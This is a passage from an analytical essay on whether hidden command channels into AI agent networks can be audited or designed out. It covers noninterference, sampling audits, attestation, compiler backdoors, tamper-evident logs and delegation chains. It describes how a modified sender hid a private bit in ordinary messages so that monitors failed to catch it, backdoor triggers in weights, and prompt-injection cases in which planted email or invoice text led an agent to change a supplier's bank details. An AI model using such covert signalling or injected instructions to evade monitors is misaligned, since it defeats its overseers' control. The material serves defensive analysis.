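A narrow definition might cover only routes that someone built to carry instructions. In the four-server network, it would include the management routes, the system, developer and user messages, and the links between agents that the owner set up. Even if all 132 pairs of agents counted, it would leave out 12 of the 192 routes, the tool messages, which bring web pages, emails and strangers' invoices to the agents. A company could therefore comply fully while an outsider commanded its agents by email. The definition would also leave out triggers in the weights and message boards that agents improvise.

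A broad definition might cover anything that can change what a node does. This would include the planted invoice, but it would also require a company with 5,000 customers and 200 suppliers to declare all 5,200 as operators, along with the author of every web page its agents might read. No company could list all those authors, so every company would be in breach, and officials could choose whom to pursue.

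The two readings of "manipulate" in Anthropic's appeal raised the same problem. The dissent's reading excluded a supplier that was open about its restrictions, while the majority's could arguably cover any company that trains a model.

Thresholds for reliability and range of action would help, but somebody would have to measure both for every input. It may be easier for the company to start by listing the few agent actions that could cause serious harm, such as paying a new supplier, deleting records or changing another agent's instructions, and then declare everyone who can bring about each one. A supplier whose invoices can trigger a payment would stay in the register, but the forecaster who can only postpone a delivery would drop out.

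This would make the register shorter and more useful, but it would miss harm that builds up from many small actions. The company would also still have to work out who belongs on the register. For example, an owner who declares payments dangerous still has to discover that whoever writes an invoice can cause one.

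## What an audit can and cannot establish

An owner who tries to list everyone able to cause a payment needs a way to check that the list is complete. Audits are the obvious way, and they do find hidden channels, but the argument's fourth premise is that they can rarely show that there are none. How far this is true depends largely on the node and on how much of it the auditor can examine.

### One decision and one unlisted port

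Suppose a node that pays invoices has two inputs. One is a listed channel that carries a manager's decision to approve or refuse. The other is an undeclared maintenance port, which is either silent or carrying a signal.

| Manager's decision | Unlisted port | Honest node | Compromised node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Silent | Pays | Pays |
| Approve | Signal | Pays | Pays |
| Refuse | Silent | Does not pay | Does not pay |
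| Refuse | Signal | Does not pay | Pays |

The auditor wants to establish that no unlisted input affects the node's actions. For each decision, the node must therefore act the same way whether or not the port carries a signal. The compromised node fails this test because the signal makes it pay after a refusal.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this property *noninterference*. They model a system as a machine that takes commands one at a time and shows each user some output. A group does not interfere with a user if removing the group's commands from any possible sequence of commands leaves the output the user sees after that sequence unchanged. In the example, the group is anyone using the unlisted port, and the output is what the node does. Goguen and Meseguer also define a policy they call channel control, under which two groups can affect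 each other only through a chosen set of commands. If that set is the register of listed channels, the policy comes close to what the visibility rule is meant to achieve.

Noninterference is not quite the same as the absence of hidden control. It forbids unlisted inputs from having any effect, so an unlisted port that only adds a line to the node's status report would violate it, even if nobody could command the node through that port. It also allows some hidden control, because a node could satisfy it and still obey an order stored in a model's weights, which needs no unlisted input, or a trigger phrase in an invoice, which arrives through a listed one.

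### Why the log of one run is not enough

An auditor can check some rules with a complete log of a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. One log is not enough to check noninterference, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what would have happened in a different run, without the unlisted commands. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties* because they apply to the whole set of a system's possible runs.

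On a day when the hidden port is not used, an honest node and a compromised one produce identical logs. Even when the port is used, the logs may not be enough to tell them apart, because an AI agent that paid a doubtful invoice after a signal might have paid it anyway.

If a node always does the same thing in the same circumstances, one pair of runs that differ only in the unlisted input can expose a channel, but showing that there is no channel requires testing every such pair. The node in the table has only two pairs, so an auditor could test it completely in four runs. A node with 100 yes-or-no inputs, one of them unlisted, has 2⁹⁹ pairs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 20 trillion years.

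AI agents usually behave somewhat randomly, so comparing one run with a signal to one run without it proves little. If a signal raised the chance that an agent would pay a doubtful invoice from 50% to 60%, an auditor would need roughly 400 runs with the signal and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

A product can be unsafe even if it follows a design that an audit approved. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The specification looks safe because the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a product that always outputs the secret also meets it. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for automatically checking requirements such as secrecy, and all of them have to compare several runs of the system.

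### What no general method can decide

No tool can examine every program's code, without running it, and correctly decide whether the program obeys only the people on a given list. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

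No audit method can determine for every possible program whether it will open a hidden channel. A program could, for example, start a calculation and open a hidden port if the calculation ever finishes. An auditor who could always tell whether such a program would open the port could also tell whether any calculation would finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

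Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found a similar limit for permissions in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They describe a computer's permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. A fixed set of commands can add or remove rights and create new rows and columns. An auditor may want to know whether any sequence of commands could give an untrusted program a particular right. No algorithm can answer this for every such system, because the table can grow without limit and so can imitate the memory of any computer. A network whose agents start new agents and pass powers to them closely resembles such a system.

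These theorems support the premise less than they seem to, because they rule out only a single method that works for every system. Harrison and colleagues make this point themselves by noting that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet one can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is not. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that such systems were "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the paper's account of how hard that check is. In the same year as the Harrison paper, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose security an auditor could decide in time proportional to its size.

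An auditor can also refuse to approve any system that its builder cannot prove safe. This would reject some harmless systems, but it would not require an algorithm that works on every system.

In auditing AI models, the number of possible inputs is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. A model that reads exactly 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has finitely many inputs, so an auditor could in principle try them all, but the total is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros, which is far too many to try in practice.

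### A kernel with a proof

The best-known system with a proof of this kind is seL4, a small operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls which other programs can use which parts of memory and which devices. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked the proof. They assumed that every program running on the kernel was malicious and cooperating with the others, and that the attacker knew the whole system's code and configuration. Even then, no program could learn the contents of a partition (a walled-off part of the system) that the policy kept secret from it. An earlier proof, which matters more for commands, had shown that a program could change only what its permissions allowed.

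*Verified information flow security*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, explains that the proof starts from the machine's permission settings and derives the permitted flows of information from them. The settings work rather like a register of listed channels, except that the kernel enforces the settings.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some low-level instructions were correct. They excluded timing channels, which they thought nobody could fully eliminate on modern commodity hardware. They also had to forbid devices from writing directly to memory, which AI chips normally do. A server's baseboard management controller is part of the hardware they assumed to be correct.

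Experience since then suggests both the proof and the caveats matter. The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found the kind of defect the proofs rule out in the verified code. In the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code.

Such proofs are getting much easier to produce. Proving that seL4's code matched its specification took about 25 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to help verify xv6, a 6,657-line kernel that was not designed for verification. This took 102 days, including building the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs. Their theorem does not yet cover noninterference, so it does not rule out one program leaking data to another. But noninterference proofs exist for a few other systems. The survey *Formalization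 of security* (2026) lists one for a simple ARM kernel that isolates programs from each other.

The premise is therefore too pessimistic about small systems built to be checked, but it is much more accurate for AI agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026), which describes running teams of agents on the seL4 kernel, points out that the kernel controls which agents can exchange messages but does not check what the messages contain. A proof about the kernel therefore can't establish whether an agent will obey an instruction in an invoice. To prove that, somebody would first have to specify exactly how the agent should respond to every possible invoice. Alhindi's prototype also used a version of seL4 that the existing proofs do not cover.

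### Three hundred clean nodes

Where there is no proof, auditors have to rely on inspection, and in a large network they can usually inspect only a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 300 nodes at random from 10,000, inspects each one perfectly and finds no hidden channels. If a share *p* of the nodes had one, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%, but about 100 of the 10,000 nodes could still have one.

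An intruder may need to compromise far fewer nodes. If ten of the 10,000 nodes were compromised, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 26% of the time. The auditor would have to inspect about 2,600 nodes to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If only one node were compromised, the auditor would have to inspect 9,500 to have the same chance of catching it.

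Real inspections also miss things. If an inspection detects a hidden channel with probability *s*, the limit becomes roughly 0.99% divided by *s*.

| Chance that an inspection detects a hidden channel | Limit after 300 clean results | In 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 56% | 1.8% | About 180 |
| 10% | 9.9% | About 1,000 |
| 1% | 99% | Nearly all |

In Microsoft's test, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 56% of the edited model files. Usually nobody knows an audit's detection rate, because measuring it requires examples of the kind of hidden channel the auditor is looking for.

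Rare triggers can easily cause an inspection to miss a compromised agent. Suppose a compromised agent misbehaves on one input in a million, and the auditor tries 10,000 random inputs on each of 300 agents from a network of 10,000. Each inspection of a compromised agent then has about a 1% chance of hitting the trigger. Even if every agent in the network were compromised, the audit would have about a 5% chance of finding no misbehavior in all three million tries.

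Choosing the nodes at random does not help with this, because the attacker chooses the trigger. If the trigger is a string of 16 random lower-case letters, there are about 4 × 10²² possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 1.4 million years. For cryptographic backdoors that provably cannot be triggered without a key, *s* is practically zero, and no number of clean results sets any limit.

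If 300 agents run on one set of weights, inspecting each agent's weights means inspecting the same file 300 times. This can help the auditor, because one careful examination of the file covers every agent that uses it, but the auditor can't then count the agents as 300 separate pieces of evidence.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the auditor can test all 10,000 nodes, ten of which are compromised. The test flags 99% of compromised nodes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, it will flag 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 compromised nodes and 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 clean ones, so only about ten of the roughly 110 alarms will be real.

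The share of nodes that are compromised matters as much as the quality of the test. In Microsoft's test of model files, GPT-6 Astra caught 72.8% of the edited files and wrongly flagged one of 103 unedited ones. More than half of the files were edited, so a flag was strong evidence of editing. If only ten files in 10,000 were edited, the same rates would produce about seven real alarms and 97 false ones. (This is rough, since one file out of 103 is not much to base a rate on.)

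A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 110 flagged nodes to about eleven, ten of them real, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But if something harmless set off the first test, such as an unusual but legitimate round of training, it would probably set off a similar test too. The auditor would then need a different kind of evidence, such as a clean copy of the file or an explanation from whoever trained the model.

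### What messages alone can show

Watching traffic takes less work than inspecting nodes. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how much watching traffic can establish under conditions that favour the auditor. An agent with access to private records sends one message to a receiver whose way of responding is fixed. The auditor reads the message and may see what the receiver does. The auditor also knows how an authorised sender would behave, how common each kind of private record is, and exactly how often each message occurs. The auditor lacks only trustworthy information about which record was behind which message.

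In the simplest example, the sender reads an incident report and passes it along one of 16 routes. Each message names the route and contains one extra bit. An authorised sender sets this bit at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Another sender copies it from a private part of the record, where 0 and 1 are equally common. Both senders route every incident correctly, and each message and each action by the receiver occurs as often with one sender as with the other. No test of the messages and actions can distinguish the two senders, even though only the second reveals a private bit, and does so in every message.

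The paper is about leaks, but the example also applies to commands. One of the receiver's actions depends on the extra bit. With the second sender, that action follows the private bit exactly. If the private bit is an order someone gave the sender, the receiver is obeying it, and the frequencies the auditor can observe have not changed.

An auditor can infer a range of possible leakage from the observed messages, and the range usually starts at no leak beyond what the task requires. An auditor who knows exactly how often each message is sent for each route can narrow the range to a single value only if each route determines either the authorised message or the rest of the private record. In the first case the sender has no choice of wording, and in the second it has nothing further to reveal. Observing more messages does not help, because the auditor already knows the exact frequencies.

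Pandey and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on an invented routing task with 64 records. One modified sender sent a private bit by choosing among ordinary messages. A receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy was 98.60%, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender. A second modified sender was also meant to keep the frequency of each message the same, and the receiver recovered its bit in 97.72% of rounds.

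The table gives the chance that a monitor rated the modified sender's output as more suspicious than the honest sender's, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Messages per judgement | First sender | Second sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks structure, wording or predictability | 1 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Knows the first sender's method | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the first sender's method | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
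| Knows the private bit and how to read it | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A monitor that knew the method did much better against the first sender, but even with 16 messages to judge from, it caught only 56% of the manipulated sets at the threshold Pandey and colleagues used. Against the second sender, only a monitor that knew the private bit did well.

This evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task, and a sender in regular use might be easier to catch. For example, if the same private fact kept coming up, a monitor that could read the bit would detect the repetition within a few rounds.

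Restricting the messages worked better than watching them. When software replaced each message with a standard form that gave only the route, recovery of the private bit fell to 49.95%, which is chance, and every incident still took the same route as before. This works because the receiver needs only one of 16 answers, so it would not work for a receiver that needs free text.

### Harm spread across several agents

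Monitoring can also fail because it covers one agent at a time. Hu and Wang (2026) found in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that monitors that check each message or step separately can miss harm that appears only when the pieces are combined. They also found that a stronger detector does not help if each piece looks ordinary.

A permissions check can go wrong in the same way. Meta's Rule of Two, a rough guideline, says that no single agent should have all three of exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to make changes or send things out. Alhindi applied the rule to a team of five agents that handled a small firm's invoices. Each agent passed when checked alone. But the agents sent text to one another, so words from a stranger's email could reach agents that saw private records and could act on them. When the check included these paths, four of the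 five agents failed.

Alhindi then tested the team with a malicious email. In 23 of 40 runs the planted note reached the coordinating agent, which had no access to the mailbox, and in seven the coordinator changed a supplier's bank account details. After Alhindi replaced the agent that read email with an ordinary program that extracted a few fixed fields, no part of the note reached any agent in another 40 runs.

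The check used the list of permissions and links that the system enforces, so it could predict where the note could go before the team ran. It therefore avoids the limits on what messages can reveal. However, it also flags agents that are only at risk, since a path for text is not yet a command channel. It also requires a fixed team, because the auditor would have to redo the analysis each time an agent started a new agent or opened a new link.

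### Four levels of access

What an auditor can find depends first of all on what the auditor may examine.

| Access to | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Behaviour that the auditor's own tests set off | Rare triggers, logins that need a secret key, and management routes |
| Logs | Who used the recorded channels, when, and for what | Unused channels, unrecorded routes, and whether an order changed anything |
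| Weights | Differences from a clean copy, and how the model behaves when the auditor changes one input | Anything already in the clean copy, and every route outside the model |
| Physical hardware | Modems, controllers and firmware missing from the register | What the weights will make the model do, and functions hidden inside a chip |

Each kind of access can reveal control channels that the others miss. An engineer who opens a server may find a second management controller that no test of the agents would reveal, but will learn nothing about a trigger phrase. An auditor with the model weights may find the trigger phrase but will not learn about the controller.

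Of the four, only logs can show what happened last month. But an auditor has to rely on whoever kept them, and even METR's investigators, whom OpenAI had invited, needed several attempts to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. Logs are also poor evidence of noninterference, because they rarely contain two runs that differ only in an unlisted input. An auditor with the weights can produce such pairs by running the model twice from the same point and changing only that input. An auditor who can only query the model over the internet can do some of this too.

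Inspecting a chip's circuits usually destroys the chip, so an auditor can inspect only a sample and must assume the rest are the same. The calculation for 300 clean nodes then applies to chips too.

The owner of the four-server network could let an auditor test the 12 agents, read the logs and open every server. That would cover most of the 12 management routes and some of the messages between agents. But if the agents run on a Claude or GPT model, the owner doesn't have the weights, and only the model's developer could let the auditor examine them.

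## Letting nodes obey only listed channels

An owner who can't prove that a node has no hidden channels can try to build a node on which hidden channels would have no effect. Such a node acts on a command only if it arrives through a listed channel. The overseer then has to check a short list of accepted commands and the software that enforces it, instead of searching for every route into the machine. This is the strongest technical reply to the argument against full enforcement. The objection to it is the argument's fifth premise, that technical remedies depend on parties who themselves hold control.

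### One command, step by step

Suppose the company with four servers wants to add a supplier to its list of approved payees. The program that makes payments runs on one of the servers and is ordinary software, not an AI agent.

The process begins with a measured start-up. Code built permanently into the server's chip computes a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The firmware then hashes the next piece of software, and so on up to the payment program. The chip keeps a running value *m*, and each time a piece *c* loads, it replaces *m* with

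H(*m* ‖ H(*c*)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Software can add to this value but can't reset it. Altered firmware therefore can't hide itself, because the chip recorded its hash before it ran.

The next step is attestation. A manager's computer sends the server a random number, and the chip signs that number together with *m* and a public key that the payment program has just created. The chip's maker has certified the signing key, which should never leave the chip. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one.

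The manager's computer then looks up *m* in a public log of approved software, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The log arranges its hashes in a tree, so proving that it contains one release out of a million takes only about 20 hashes. A supplier sending this company a doctored version would have to enter it in the log, where others could ask about it, or leave it out, in which case the computer would refuse to connect. The log's keeper could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to compare copies.

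The manager now sends the command, which gives the action, the supplier's name and bank account, the intended server, a serial number and an expiry time. The manager's signature covers all of it. The payment program has a list of public keys and the actions each key can authorize. It rejects commands that are signed with an unknown key, reuse a serial number or have expired.

Because a false supplier could be expensive, the program also requires signatures from two of the company's three managers. If an intruder had an independent 1% chance of stealing each manager's signing key, the chance of getting at least two would be about 0.03%. The real chance is probably higher, because the managers are likely to use the same kind of laptop and fall for the same kind of email.

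The server must also refuse everything else. For the 12 management routes, this means removing the four remote logins and letting the four update services install only releases in the log. The four baseboard management controllers are harder to restrict. If someone used one to restart a server with different software, *m* would change and the next attestation would expose it. But the measurement covers only the software loaded at startup. A controller that can write to a running server's memory could alter the payment program afterward, so the owner would have to remove that ability or have the controller's firmware measured and approved too.

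### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a large system along these lines called Private Cloud Compute, which since 2024 has handled AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed it to protect users' data, but keeping administrators out of a machine also stops them from sending it commands.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a ban on privileged runtime access, even for staff dealing with an outage. The nodes have no remote shell (a program for typing commands to a distant machine), no interactive debugger and no way to load extra code while running. Only logs and measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave a node. Before Apple certifies a node, several Apple teams cross-check data about the hardware, and an outside observer monitors the process. Independent auditors report on this process every quarter, according to Apple, but they give no opinion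 on the AI services that the nodes run.

A user's device encrypts each request so that only nodes whose measured software appears in the public log can read it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that outside researchers can also download each release, run it on a Mac with small changes, and modify or debug it.

| Question | User's device | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
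| Has Apple certified this node? | Checks the certificate before sending data | Can study how devices make the check |
| Is its measured software in the public log? | Checks before sending data | Can check that the log is consistent |
| What does that software do? | Cannot check | Can run and study the published programs, and read the source code of some |
| Does the chip report its software truthfully? | Relies on the maker | Mostly relies on the maker |

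Apple logs a release's measurement before devices will accept the release, but promises to publish the software within 90 days, or sooner if relevant updates come out. A harmful release could therefore run for weeks before outside researchers could examine it, although Apple could not remove its log entry undetected.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on users' devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol, with some deviations. Outsiders can't compile Apple's source code into a program identical to Apple's, so they can't easily confirm that the code and the program match. The two seemed to differ in one case, where the source code included a check on a credential's signature but Apple's servers accepted a request with the signature blanked. The servers also accepted supposedly single-use tokens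 two to five times. Neither flaw gave anyone control of a node.

Another flaw was closer to a hidden control channel. An attacker could have used it to place files on a node during start-up, in a part of the disk that attestation did not measure. Those files could change how the node's programs behaved, so an altered node could look identical to a clean one, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. The researcher who found the flaw used it to redirect records about AI requests, but tested it only in Apple's research environment. Apple paid a $150,000 reward and fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the official record, says an attacker with a privileged position in the network could possibly leak sensitive information. The flaw is evidence against relying on attestation alone, but Apple's decision to let outsiders run the software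 helped the researcher find it.

### What the measurement leaves out

The security firm Trail of Bits found similar gaps in the system that lets WhatsApp's AI features process private messages. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. The system loaded some settings after taking its measurement, so an insider at WhatsApp's owner, Meta, could have made it run malicious code without changing the attestation. The attestation also lacked a fresh random number, so someone who broke into one node could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

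Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation mistakes, not flaws in the basic approach, but expects other companies to repeat them. That seems likely, because a measurement must cover everything that can change what a node does, and identifying all of that is much the same task as listing every command channel. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, the 2026 contents list of Apple's security guide includes settings that can change while a node is running. Apple at least lists which programs use them.

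The log can cover more than programs. Meta's system compares measurements with a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) includes the models' weights among the things made public through this log. A review by NCC Group (2025), another security firm, also covered proofs for the models' prompts. Such proofs could let outsiders check that Grok is running the system prompts xAI publishes.

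### Who can still command the node

The fifth premise is right that someone always keeps control. Google has a system similar to Apple's, called Private AI Compute, and states that administrators cannot access the work its protected nodes do. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system and concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that it protects users well against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still decide to expose their data. It could approve a modified server, and it also designs the chips, which have to process the data unencrypted. Cryptographic methods could in theory avoid this, but they are far too slow for modern AI. A chip that carries out commands could likewise contain a way to receive secret ones.

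Whoever approves updates has similar power. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gave Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. In June 2026, Apple extended its system to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation now depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a public-style ledger of the hardware, in which nobody can change old entries unnoticed. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the software hosting the system is open source and outsiders can inspect it. But Apple alone still decides which software its devices will accept.

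The design still makes secret control harder. Apple can command every node by approving a new release, but that is a listed channel and the release leaves a permanent public entry. Because the design requires two vendors, a dishonest one may need the other's help. The premise is true, but it doesn't follow that every party with control can use it unobserved. A chip maker probably still could, through a function hidden in its own chip.

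Attackers can also defeat chips made in good faith. Two physical attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extracted secrets from processors designed to protect them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic. Both attacks require someone to install a device in the machine, so the danger comes mainly from people with access to the data centre or the supply chain. Apple limits the harm from physical attacks by preventing an intruder from routing a chosen user's requests to a compromised node. This protects data better than it prevents unauthorised commands, because one compromised node may be enough to make a false payment.

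*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using only software, without physical access. The chips use that secret to derive the key that signs their attestations, so a thief could presumably sign a false report that an insecure machine was fully updated. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protection systems in February and April 2026. A software update can't give a chip a new root secret, so an owner would need to replace or exclude any chip whose secret had leaked.

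### The compiler argument

Even if the chip is trustworthy and everyone can read the approved program's source code, the program may contain functions that the source code doesn't show. A compiler turns source code into the instructions that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both functions again. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code, and new versions compiled with it would still contain them.

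Reading the source code would not reveal a backdoor that the compiler inserts. Comparing copies compiled by several people would not reveal it either if they all used the same compiler. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and the argument also applies to firmware and chips.

David A. Wheeler's reply, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, is *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose an auditor has a suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s*, and an unrelated compiler *T*. The auditor does the following:

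1. Compile *s* with *T* to make a new compiler, *B*. It should behave as *s* specifies, although its instructions will differ from those of *A*.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to make *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* came from compiling *s* with itself, and compiling always gives the same result, then an uncorrupted *A* will be identical to *C*. Thompson's hidden functions would make them differ, unless *T* contained a matching trick. The auditor needs to be confident only that *T* doesn't contain that trick. Wheeler used the method to detect a deliberately corrupted compiler and to check the widely used compiler GCC.

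This answers Thompson's example well, but a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which could itself be harmful. The method also requires repeatable compiling, which outsiders can't yet do with Apple's system. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to retrain it on the same data with independent software and compare the weights. That would be enormously expensive, and small differences in arithmetic would usually produce different weights even without tampering.

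### Approved software that does something extra

A device can also check a program's identity without determining what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with two photo-processing programs in a small model of an Apple service. Both programs were in the approved log, passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs. But one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data for each photograph. Husain and Nguyen could use that data to rebuild, almost exactly, the small version of the photograph that the program had learned from.

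They did not test Apple's real servers and have no evidence that Apple does this. Their example also works only if the log's keeper approved both programs. The programs had different hashes, so an expert could have compared them and perhaps noticed the extra calculation. Comparing two sets of model weights this way would be much harder.

Husain and Nguyen recommend restricting what a program can store and where it can send data, and having an independent party verify those restrictions. Filters on agents' outgoing messages serve a similar purpose. These limits help even if nobody fully understands the program.

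### Records that nodes can't quietly change

Attestation establishes what software a node started with. To learn what the node did later, an overseer needs records that the node can't rewrite. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for this that works even if some nodes are malicious.

Each node logs every message it sends or receives, and each entry includes a hash of the previous entry. When the node sends a message, it also signs the latest hash, which commits it to its history up to that point. Other nodes, called witnesses, collect the log and run the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the node's software. If the outputs don't match, the signed log is evidence against the node. If the node gives two witnesses different histories, its signatures on both are also evidence against it. An honest node can use its own log to answer false accusations.

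PeerReview guarantees that witnesses will eventually detect any fault "whose effects are observed by a correct node", meaning a node that follows the protocol. This assumes that each node has at least one correct witness and that messages eventually arrive. A node that doesn't answer can't be proved faulty, but the others will keep it marked as suspected.

Dealings that never affect an honest node go undetected because the evidence comes from messages that honest nodes hold. Suppose the orders agent and the invoices agent are both compromised and exchange a secret message. Both can leave it out of their logs, and nobody else has a signed copy. If the invoices agent then asks the honest payment program to pay a supplier, witnesses will replay the invoices agent's recorded inputs and expose the agent if those inputs don't explain the request. But the orders agent could sign a false order that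 makes the payment look normal, and then the replay would match.

AI agents create two further difficulties. First, PeerReview requires a node to give the same output whenever it gets the same inputs, so the owner would have to record the random choices behind an agent's answers and make the rest of the calculation exactly repeatable. Second, if the agent's weights contain a backdoor, the reference copy has it too. A trigger in an invoice would make both copies order the same payment, so the witnesses would detect no fault.

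MPI-SWS, the research institute behind PeerReview, argues that guaranteed detection also discourages selfish behaviour. Detection should discourage a supplier that wants to keep its customers, but it's less likely to stop an intruder who expects to have the money before anyone checks.

### Passing authority between agents

When one agent acts for another, the node that carries out the work needs evidence of where the authority came from. A signed delegation chain provides this evidence. For example, a manager might sign a statement that the orders agent may issue refunds of up to $200 until Friday. The orders agent then signs a statement that the invoices agent may pay one refund of $60 today, and the invoices agent sends both statements to the payment program with its request.

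The program checks every signature and expiry date, and checks that no agent has passed on more power than it received. It can therefore verify an unfamiliar chain when it arrives, so nobody has to list all 1,320 possible chains of three agents in advance. To withdraw the authority before it expires, the manager needs a way to tell the program that the first statement is no longer valid.

Checking each chain separately doesn't limit the total. If the orders agent may refund up to $10,000 and gives the same permission to each of the other eleven agents, no link grants more than the one before it, but together the twelve agents could pay out $120,000. To prevent this, the payment program must keep one running total of all refunds made under the manager's original grant.

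Attestation can also form chains. In Apple's system, agents can coordinate tools that run on several nodes, and a node can check other nodes on behalf of the user's device, according to the contents list published by ConductAtlas. The device therefore relies on the first node to check the others properly. Similarly, a signed delegation shows that the orders agent authorised a refund, but not that the agent had a good reason or that nobody had tricked it.

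### Signed text that misleads an agent

A listed, signed channel can still carry an unlisted command if an AI agent is at the end of it. Suppose a known supplier's computer signs an invoice and sends it through the approved channel to a server that has passed attestation and is running the approved model and prompt. The invoice contains a sentence, perhaps added by an intruder at the supplier, that redirects the agent. This attack, called prompt injection, would pass every check so far. The signature shows which computer sent the invoice, and attestation shows that the approved agent received it, but neither prevents the invoice's text from fooling that agent.

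The payment program avoids this problem because its commands have fixed fields. An invoices agent needs to read free text, since there would otherwise be little reason to use an AI model. The company therefore has to limit what the agent can do instead.

Suppose the agent can only propose payments. The payment program, on another server, pays known suppliers up to $2,000 at a time and $20,000 a day in total. Someone with complete control of the agent could misdirect at most $20,000 a day, all of it to businesses the company already deals with. If staff check the accounts every five working days and stop anything suspicious, the most they would have to recover is $100,000. The limit is the same whether the intruder used an invoice, a trigger in the weights or a forgotten login to the agent's server. It holds only if the intruder can't also control the payment program or its server.

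Larger payments and new suppliers would still need two managers' signatures. This is weak protection if both managers rely on the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent could describe a false bank account as a routine correction. They should see the account details that the program will use, and one of them could call the supplier on a number already in the company's files. The company also has to keep approval requests rare. If a manager received 300 a day and spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them would take two and a half hours, and the manager would probably soon approve them without reading.

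Narrow permissions suit an agent that pays invoices better than one that maintains software. A maintenance agent may need to change almost any program on the servers, including the one that enforces the payment limits. The company could let it write changes but not install them, and require two people to approve each release. The reviewers would have to judge whether the agent's code contained anything hidden, which is difficult even for experts.

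## Secrecy, jurisdiction and the reasons to hide a channel

A company that requires two people to approve each release can also ask its suppliers whether anyone else can command its machines. The sixth premise is that the suppliers may have a duty or a motive to hide the answer.

### The UK's notice to Apple

British law can create such a duty. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which obliges it to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives. That can include the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that the notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance.

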